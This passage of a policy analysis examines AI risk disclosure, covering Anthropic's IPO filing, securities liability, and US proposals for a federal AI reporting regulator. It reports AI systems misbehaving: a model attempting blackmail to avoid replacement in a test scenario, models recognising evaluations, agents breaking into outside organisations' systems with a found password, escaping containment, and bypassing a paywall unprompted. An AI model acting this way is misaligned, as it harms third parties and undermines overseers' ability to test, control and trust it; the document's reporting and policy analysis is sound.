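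The committee's proposal would not have filled that gap either. Investors might have learned more about how a frontier developer uses its models internally, since "internal operations" would include using them to build new ones, but they would not have learned about a dangerous test result that had no material effect on the business.

The Dodd-Frank Act requires the SEC to promptly publish an assessment of each of the committee's recommendations and announce what action, if any, it intends to take. Under the same section, the SEC need not agree with the committee or act on its advice, so it could satisfy the law with a short public refusal.

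### Anthropic's S-1 and the listing

Anthropic's registration statement (Form S-1) was a much better test of Atkins's view than the 8-Ks, because frontier AI is the company's main business. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft. SEC staff can comment on such a draft for months before investors see anything. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company must publish the S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors.

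Anthropic made the filing public on 26 October and set a price range on 10 November. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Before trading began, investors had 24 days to study a filing that the SEC had first received in draft almost five months earlier.

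Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT. A draft that journalists saw in September had about 80 pages of risk factors out of 261 (Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*). SEC rules require a summary when the risk factor section exceeds 15 pages, because long lists of warnings tend to hide the important ones. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

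SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15 per cent, to risk factors, compared with Anthropic's 28 per cent. This difference is weak evidence of whose models are more dangerous, because AI is only part of SpaceX's business, alongside rockets and a satellite network, while Anthropic has talked about the dangers of AI since its founding. A company can also fill many pages with warnings without including any findings.

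### What Anthropic told investors in detail

Anthropic gave the most specific account of past events. It disclosed that four of its models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error in tests run with an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, one model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to escape human oversight or had coordinated with each other.

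Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. It warned that further pauses could reduce revenue and let competitors get ahead. It also said it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool in September 2025 to attack about 30 targets, a few of them successfully (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

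These disclosures fit the idea of materiality well because the delay set back development, and a company whose model enters a stranger's computer may be sued. Anthropic was similarly concrete about its dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic warned that customers might postpone purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

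### Test results and general warnings

Anthropic's warnings about what its models might do were usually less specific than its system cards, where it publishes test results for new models. In May 2025, it reported a small trial in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent on average, while those with only ordinary internet access scored 25 per cent. In the S-1, Anthropic warned that misuse "in the domain of biology, could result in even greater harm" than cyberattacks. An investor could not tell from that sentence that the company had measured the danger.

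The same system card reported that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of an invented scenario in which an engineer was about to replace it. Anthropic told investors that models might show "behaviour resembling blackmail". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* presented this as a warning about future systems, while Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reported that Anthropic had already observed similar conduct. Since two newspapers read the filing differently, an ordinary investor might well have missed that the company had already seen such behaviour in tests.

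However, the S-1 was franker than Anthropic's earlier statements about models recognising when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. According to Fortune (2025), evaluators found signs of such recognition in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic said then that this did not undermine its conclusion that the model was safe. A year later, in the September draft of its S-1, it called models' awareness of tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

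One reason may be that newer models had become harder to test. Companies also have a legal reason to be pessimistic in their risk factors, because a clear warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that they were misled. Companies publish system cards at product launches, when they have more reason to reassure people.

Anthropic was also fairly open about its internal use of Claude. It said that Claude wrote a growing share of its code and increasingly carried out its safety research, so misbehaviour by the model could damage that work or introduce faults into later models. It added that its measures of progress could lag, and that it might notice a major acceleration only after it had happened. Investors received these warnings but not the risk assessments that developers summarise confidentially for California.

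Critics faulted Anthropic's IPO filing for different reasons. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company wrote little about risks to anyone other than investors, and proposed a second prospectus for the public.

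Chakravorti's complaint is really about the law, which requires a company to explain what could harm the investment. A company can comply by writing that a catastrophe would lead to lawsuits and regulation. thezvi's criticism is harder to assess. Anthropic did write that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its staff shared the concern. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage. But an investor could not learn from those warnings which models came closest to a dangerous threshold, or how sure the company was that its safeguards worked.

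### Liability for what the S-1 left out

Anthropic had more to lose from an error in its S-1 than from one in a system card. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in the offering sue if the S-1 misstated a material fact or omitted one that the law required. Unlike investors suing under Rule 10b-5, they do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from the protection it gives companies' statements about the future.

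Section 11 limits each investor's recovery to the offer price, so damages could in theory reach the $81.3 billion that the offering raised. Actual damages would be far lower, because investors can recover only their losses and the company can subtract any fall in the share price that it proves had another cause. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The offer price also limits claims by people who paid more on the first day. If an investor bought at the $83 offer price and the shares later fell to $60 because of an omitted finding, the claim would be $23 a share. Someone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 would have the same claim, because damages would be measured from $83. If the shares fell only to $90, that person would have lost $21.50 a share but could recover nothing under Section 11.

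Later buyers may have trouble proving that Section 11 covers them. In 2023 the Supreme Court confirmed that investors suing under that section must have bought shares issued under the registration statement they are challenging. Anthropic's employees, apart from its founders, could sell up to 10 per cent of their existing holdings from the first day of trading. Once those shares mixed with the new ones, a buyer on the Nasdaq might not be able to show which kind they had bought. Such a buyer could still sue under Rule 10b-5, but would have to prove intent to deceive, or at least recklessness.

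The wording about blackmail raises a legal problem because a warning that something "could" happen may mislead if it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim against Facebook for warning that others might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Blackmail in an invented scenario is different from actual misuse, so a court might not treat it as a risk that had already come true.

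Anthropic also has a good answer to claims about findings it had published in its system cards. It could argue that repeating an old test result would not have changed the total mix of information available to investors. That argument would not work for findings it had kept private. Section 11 therefore puts the most pressure on a developer to disclose material findings about unreleased models.

An article on the website The State of AI described a dilemma for Anthropic's lawyers. If they used the language of the company's safety researchers, they would give opponents a document admitting that Anthropic's main product might be catastrophically dangerous. If they softened that language, a current researcher's public statements would contradict the filing. The article argued that softening it might be worse. That seems right for an S-1, because contradictory statements from inside the company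 would help an investor prove that Anthropic knew more than it disclosed.

The stricter liability could also make companies more careful about safety claims. Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and corrected it three days later (Anthropic 2026). One correction was that testers had attacked only a key component of the monitoring system. Readers of a voluntary report could simply note the change. If Anthropic had made the same mistake in an S-1 and sold shares before correcting it, investors might have sued, provided the mistake was material.

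### How investors responded

Anthropic's offering provides little evidence on whether disclosure makes capital cheaper for companies that manage risk well, as Strauss and colleagues expect. Anthropic increased the number of shares from 825 million to about 980 million and priced them above its original range, and the shares still rose sharply on the first day. Investors were willing to buy after 93 pages of warnings, but they might have paid even more for a company with fewer risks, or admired Anthropic for discussing its risks.

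If Anthropic's public shareholders later become unhappy about safety, they will have little power to change the company. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a trust created to protect the company's public mission elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote either, so they would have to sell their shares or sue.

On the day of Anthropic's listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems were safe, and said that neither business nor political pressure would change this (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic had already warned investors what such pauses could cost. But thezvi read the S-1 as saying that the company would not slow the pace of progress alone. Amodei's broad promise would be difficult to enforce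 under Rule 10b-5, because investors would have to show that it was false or misleading when he made it.

### OpenAI's confidential draft

OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) announced on 8 June that OpenAI had also sent the SEC a draft. The company said it expected the news to leak. It had not decided when to go public and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In November, after OpenAI had put off the listing, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready in 2027 (The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026)).

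A confidential draft gives SEC staff some influence over what OpenAI eventually tells investors, but the public learns nothing until the company decides to proceed. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's finance chief as saying that once a company is listed, "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you".

Anthropic warned its shareholders that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. Those shareholders therefore have a financial interest in what OpenAI discovers about its models, although OpenAI has no duty to tell them.

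### When AI agents reached outside systems

In OpenAI's best-known incident, its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face gave the first public notice of the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Investors and officials could therefore have read about the attack four days before OpenAI learned of its probable role.

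That sequence limits what a faster reporting deadline could have achieved. A 72-hour deadline, counted from the day of OpenAI's discovery, would have given the company until 23 July to tell officials, and California's 15-day deadline would have given it until 4 August. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, but no state law then in force required even a confidential one.

Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. Its models entered other organisations' systems during tests as early as April, at least three months before it announced on 30 July that they had breached three organisations. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic said in the S-1 that it had notified all the affected organisations, but did not name them.

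During the summer and early autumn, Anthropic had announced the incidents that its S-1 later described, although NDTV's report called them "previously undisclosed". For investors, the October filing added a description for which the company could be liable. A voluntary announcement had reached the public almost three months before the filing that securities law required.

Few laws clearly required any of the earlier notices. The SEC's Item 1.05, which can require listed companies to tell investors about cyber incidents, did not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was listed. It might not have applied even if they had been, because the SEC defines a cyber incident as one that endangers the company's own systems or information. A listed developer whose agent breaks into someone else's computers therefore does not have to report it under Item 1.05 unless the event also endangers the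 developer's own systems or data.

State laws on stolen personal data have a similar limit. They generally require the organisation that holds the data to notify the people affected. When Anthropic's model reached personal data in another organisation's system, that organisation would normally have had this duty. It could not notify anyone until it knew about the intrusion, so Anthropic's notice was important even if no American disclosure law required it.

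The European Union's Code of Practice came closest to covering these events because it set a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches. It is less clear how the deadline applies to a model still in testing, and a confidential report to the AI Office would not have informed investors in any case.

Strauss and colleagues' proposed item would have covered more of these events than Item 1.05 does. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training, while Anthropic suspended certain tests and paused some of its riskier training environments. Those interruptions affected operations, so a listed developer might have had to file an 8-K if it judged them material. The disruption caused by pausing would have triggered the filing, so a developer that carried on as usual after the same incident could have avoided it.

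On 25 October, the day before its S-1 became public, Anthropic announced a smaller incident in which Claude had got past a paywall, without human authorisation, to reach total voter counts for the state of Georgia. The counts were public information, so the cost to Anthropic was probably trivial and few investors would have considered the event material. Safety officials might still want to know that a model had bypassed an access control without being told to.

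Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had public shareholders when most of these incidents came to light, so we cannot tell from their behaviour whether a listing makes a developer disclose sooner. It might not, because the law would generally have let a listed company that considered a July incident material, but had no specific 8-K item to report it under, wait until its next quarterly report, due around 10 August. Google and Meta are already subject to these rules, but each has hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue, so a brief intrusion by one of its agents could be a serious safety finding without being material to its shareholders.

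## Proposals for a US federal regulator of AI disclosure, 2025–2026

No federal AI law required OpenAI or Anthropic to tell the government when their agents entered other organisations' computers in 2026. By the end of that year, the White House, members of Congress and people in the industry had proposed five bodies to oversee some form of AI disclosure at the federal level: the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and an industry-funded body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The proposals also differed on whether the state reporting laws should remain in force.

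### Executive Order 14365 and the FCC

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, mainly to stop states from regulating AI. It created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the order, the FCC's chairman also had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, within 90 days after the Commerce Department published a review of state AI laws.

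The order did not specify what developers would report, to whom or how soon. The FCC could have written a demanding standard, or one so weak that its main effect was to preempt California's SB 53. It does not seem to have adopted either. Broadband Breakfast's late November 2026 list of the year's main attempts to override state AI laws included the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but no FCC standard.

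The FCC would have had trouble defending a standard in court. Its governing statute covers communication by wire and radio, which does not include training a model. Models reach customers over the internet, but banks do too, and that does not put banking under the FCC's authority. In 2019, in a dispute over internet service, a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state rules in a field where it had disclaimed its own power to regulate.

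In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. No court had settled the matter, because Colorado replaced its act in May, before a judge ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

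### Voluntary reviews before release

The executive order of June 2026 asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a model before release, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary. Government testers could find a dangerous capability before any customer had the model, earlier than an incident report could arrive, but a developer could refuse the review without breaking any law.

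The government also used compulsion around the same time. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Developers could not know whether officials would respond to a volunteered bad test result with advice or an order, so they had a reason to share less.

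### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have put CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, in charge of oversight, given it $300 million over three years, and frozen state laws on AI development for the same period (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The legal institute LawAI argued that Congress should reject the draft, but that a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

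Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety provisions in a separate one, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive developers' reports and write some of the detailed rules.

The bill sorts frontier developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large one has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A very large one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million would count as large, although it would fall below California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with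 no sales would not count as large, however much it spent. Unlike the state laws, the bill would penalize even the smallest frontier developers for failing to report an incident.

| Report | Who must make it | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in |
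| Incident with imminent risk to life | Every frontier developer | 24 hours after discovery | Law enforcement |
| Risk tests of a new model | Every frontier developer | By release | The public; the Under Secretary also gets an unredacted copy |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in |
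| Reasons for a material change to the safety framework | Large developers | 30 days after the change | The public |
| Verifier's assessment of the developer's safeguards | Outside verifier of a very large developer | At least every six months | Under Secretary; the public gets a redacted copy |
| Verifier's finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Outside verifier of a very large developer | 72 hours | Secretary of Commerce |

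The maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that filed an incident report ten days late could owe up to $10 million.

#### What counts as an incident

The bill lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the state laws, but drops the injury requirement for two of them. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a model, and any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if the intruder had done nothing with them.

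The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified, because OpenAI's agents had escaped an environment meant to contain them. The bill's exception for conduct during tests applies only to the clause on deception, and only if the test was designed to provoke deception. Anthropic's intrusions are harder to classify, because the company could have argued that it had misconfigured a test without losing control of a model. The bill doesn't define loss of control or expressly let the Under Secretary define it, so a court might have to.

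#### How a weapon finding would reach officials

A test showing that an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon would not count as an incident. The developer would have to publish the result when it released the model. Before then, a large developer would have to send the Under Secretary summaries of risks "arising from internal use". That phrase is close to California's, and a company could read either one as leaving out a weapon finding.

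Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and consider internal use as well as release. If new capabilities invalidated its last favourable assessment, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. If it thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

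Suppose a developer gets the weapon result on 1 March, and the verifier concludes on 10 March that the safeguards are no longer adequate. The Under Secretary would hear by 17 March. If the verifier also judged on 10 March that the risk was imminent, the Secretary would hear by 13 March. But the bill entitles the verifier to records only "upon request" and does not expressly require the developer to report a new result unasked, so if the verifier didn't ask until April, the process would start a month later.

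The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, whereas the state laws mostly hold developers to promises they wrote themselves. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. A model with $10 billion in expected benefits and a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage could pass, because the expected damage would be $1 billion. Unlike the test in *Basic*, the bill's test counts harm to people outside the company. However, it allows a very dangerous model if the model is valuable enough, and verifiers would have little evidence for estimating the probability.

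A developer that failed the test would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was adequate, and the developer would have to include the opinion in a report to the Under Secretary. This is close to a duty to act or explain, applied to a company instead of a regulator. The bill sets no penalty for releasing a model that the verifier considers inadequate, unless the Secretary has issued an emergency order. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticised the bill for letting developers decide whether to release models that pose serious threats.

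#### Redactions and changes to safety frameworks

Under the bill, a developer could remove material from its published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last ground is broad enough that a company could use it to hide the details of a failed safeguard. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction in the published report and keep the removed material for at least five years. It would also have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so at least one official could compare the two versions. California requires the developer to keep the full version but not to send it to the state.

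The bill is less consistent about compliance audits, which large developers would have to commission every year. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the auditor's report on request, while the general rule on redactions seems to require the full version. The bill also exempts verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but the exemption does not mention incident reports. If a journalist requested an incident report, Commerce would have to rely on the Act's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information, to withhold it.

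A developer that made a material change to its safety framework would have 30 days to publish its reasons, as under SB 53. It could therefore relax a risk threshold on 1 June, release a model the next day and wait until 1 July to explain the change. Nobody would have to approve the reasons, but the framework would still have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary.

#### Shareholders and emergency orders

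The bill defines catastrophic damage much as California does, and it likewise excludes "the loss of value of equity". The SEC would remain responsible for disclosure to investors, but the bill gives it no role in handling the reports.

Investors could be most exposed if Commerce issued an emergency order. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Commerce would have to publish only final orders, but Congress would receive a copy of either kind within three days. Customers would notice a suspended product but not a suspended training run, which shareholders might not hear about for six weeks unless the company told them.

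The same section would stop any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would gain a hearing, a written explanation and eventually court review, none of which is guaranteed in informal negotiation. Those officials could still act on other grounds, such as keeping a technology from foreign buyers.

#### Section 9(b) and state laws

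Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The word "new" might exempt laws that already exist when Congress acts, but the ban on enforcing state requirements suggests otherwise. The sponsors evidently meant to displace existing laws, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

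The bill would leave states their child safety laws, their control over which AI systems they buy, and general laws that don't target AI developers. State securities and consumer fraud laws should therefore survive. California's whistleblower protections probably would too, because the three areas the bill would preempt cover disclosure by developers, not by their employees. It is less clear that California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would survive. The federal ban would cover only knowing misstatements in a developer's release reports, so a misleading blog post would fall under general fraud law.

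Section 9(b) also protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including companies below the 10²⁶ threshold, which the rest of the bill does not regulate. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, no state could require its developer to publish risk tests, and the federal requirement would not apply either.

The bill's timing would also leave a gap between state and federal rules. Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents, and developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, states could stop receiving incident reports that day, and the federal reporting system might not open until 28 August. A developer that discovered in June that its model had been stolen might have no AI regulator to tell. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases,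 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise supported the bill, said it wanted state laws to remain until the federal replacements were ready. ARI made the same complaint and added that the preemption would be permanent, unlike the three-year freeze in the June draft.

The sponsors also narrowed the clause by limiting preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, according to *ICYMI*, a favorable account from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because its preemption reached too far, but it endorsed the FRONTIER Act as the best proposal so far.

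### The revision of 19 November

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal law but keep those that protect people more. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text by 29 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

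The effect of a federal floor depends on how courts or officials compare state laws with it. The federal law would probably preempt California's current incident rule, because that rule allows 15 days for reporting and does not cover thefts that injure nobody. But New York could enforce a 48-hour deadline if it later set one for the same incidents as the federal law. If a state required reports within 24 hours, but only when someone had been injured, its law would be stronger than the federal one on deadlines but weaker on coverage, and the outcome would depend on which of these a court compared. The bill's final text would need to specify who decides and whether they should compare whole laws or single duties.

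The floor would also remove much of the danger in the original timetable if Congress compared state laws only with federal duties already in force. If Congress compared them with duties that had not yet begun, a state could still lose a working rule before the federal one took effect.

### Homeland Security and the NSA

An outline from the Office of Senator Blackburn would send frontier developers' regular reports to the Department of Homeland Security instead of Commerce. The department would also have to let developers and their employees report critical safety incidents anonymously. Anonymous reports could reveal findings that managers wanted to keep quiet, although a detailed report might identify its author if the company's safety team is small. Developers would publish transparency reports, and federal law would displace state rules on managing catastrophic risk.

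The AI Kill Switch Act would also give Homeland Security the federal role. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with support in both parties. Homeland Security has an advantage because its cyber agency, CISA, already receives reports of computer intrusions. But CISA was more than a year late with its reporting rule under CIRCIA, which suggests it would struggle to take on another reporting system quickly.

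The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review models. The NSA breaks codes and gathers foreign intelligence, so it has cleared staff, secure facilities and deep knowledge of computer attacks. It has less claim to expertise in biology. It is also part of the Pentagon, which buys AI systems and had a public dispute with Anthropic in 2026. A developer in such a dispute might reasonably doubt the NSA's neutrality. An intelligence agency is also unlikely to inform shareholders, so the results of its reviews would need another way to reach the public.

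### A FINRA for frontier AI

Under other proposals, developers would fund their own regulator, as stockbrokers fund FINRA, which the SEC supervises. Google proposed a similar organisation for frontier AI in June 2026. In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body with federal supervision and said he wanted it working by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the SEC. Thomas, who relays these reports, had proposed such a body in April.

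The Treasury plan would give the SEC a safety supervisor's job, the reverse of the arrangement for banks, where Section 12(i) gave safety supervisors a securities regulator's job. The SEC knows how to oversee a self-regulatory organisation, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He would rather have part of CAISI do this supervision, separated from the standards institute that houses it.

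His design goes well beyond reporting. Every developer of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the organisation. Models would have to pass safety evaluations before any use, including by the developer's own staff. Its examiners would audit data selection, training and monitoring after release, so they could find a dangerous capability without waiting for the company to report it. A levy on companies that supply computing power would pay for this.

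Funding is one of the best arguments for the idea. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The June draft would have given CAISI about $100 million a year. At that price, the whole budget would pay for about 100 engineers. An industry levy could support a larger staff and would not depend on yearly appropriations.

Developers might control the body they paid for. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent governors a majority on the board, as at FINRA, where 12 public governors sit with 10 from the industry. A supervisor could demand a rule on a subject and write its own if the organisation responded badly. Thomas also expects developers to want their competitors examined. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while frontier AI has a handful of developers that share customers, suppliers and investors.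 These developers might compete over some rules but all oppose strict ones.

Thomas says much more about who would write the rules than about who would see the findings. FINRA is a private body, so the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it. An AI version of FINRA with no duty to publish could know more about the models than any government agency and tell investors nothing. If it reported to the SEC, the SEC would have to decide whether staff reviewing a developer's S-1 could use the examiners' findings. The FDIC had its examiners' findings about Signature Bank and did not compare them with the bank's annual report.

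A binding organisation would need a statute. Thomas suggests that the president could meanwhile sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect developers from antitrust liability while they drafted testing guidelines together. The agreement would be no more secure than President Biden's reporting rule, which relied on another part of the same Act and ended when his successor revoked the executive order that required it.

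### Comparing the candidate agencies

Commerce has the best claim on technical expertise. Its CAISI already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and has the people and methods to understand a weapon test. The SEC or the FCC would have to build the same capacity. The Energy Department also has scientists with security clearances at its nuclear laboratories, but Thomas objects that it lacks a regulatory culture. CAISI has little experience of enforcing rules, and developers may become less frank with its testers once the same department can fine them.

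None of the agencies offers much protection from the president. Thomas argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so formal independence is no longer a reason to choose the SEC over Commerce. He expects more independence from the board of a self-regulatory organisation, because only the board could remove board members. This is an advantage, but the supervisor would approve the budget and the rules and could veto new governors, so a determined president could still apply pressure.

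The FRONTIER Act does little to insulate its regulator from political pressure. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill does not mention Senate confirmation. The Secretary could also issue or lift an emergency order against the Under Secretary's advice. The requirements for written reasons and notice to Congress are therefore important because they would make a political decision easier to detect, though they would not prevent one.

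Commerce also has the most obvious conflict of interest, since promoting American industry is part of its work. Thomas lists this as a drawback but largely dismisses it, arguing that any supervisor will follow the party in power, yet a department's ordinary duties influence its staff under either party. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026, House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions on chip exports. Even without a finding of wrongdoing, a department facing such questions would have to work harder to persuade the public that it treated developers impartially.

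The SEC is the only candidate that can already require regular disclosures from listed developers, and the FTC can pursue any developer that deceives consumers. Each agency would need new legislation to take on the broader duties in these proposals. A new agency could have a clearer mission than any of them, but it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to start work. Commerce looks like the most practical agency to receive technical findings soon. The FRONTIER Act does not specify how those findings would reach shareholders before the developer chose to publish them.

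### What states and the industry want

State lawmakers of both parties have opposed broad preemption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also opposed the later push for preemption, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. In June 2026, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the House draft.

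One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed there (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it. Even so, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wants states to keep control over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online. His position is therefore closer to the FRONTIER Act than the argument over preemption suggests.

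The technology industry wants one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned at the same event that conflicting state laws would be especially costly for small businesses. His example was online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can keep. The FRONTIER Act would not solve that problem because it would leave child safety laws alone. His association has estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, nearly all of it from the extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging a bill about catastrophic risk.

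The case for uniformity is weaker for incident reports than for most AI rules. New York and Illinois both set a 72-hour deadline and California's is longer, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets all three. It would still have to send separate reports, but a single federal form with copies for the states would solve that. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, described the June draft as requiring reports to both federal and state regulators. The FRONTIER Act keeps part of this arrangement by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers under the federal rules.

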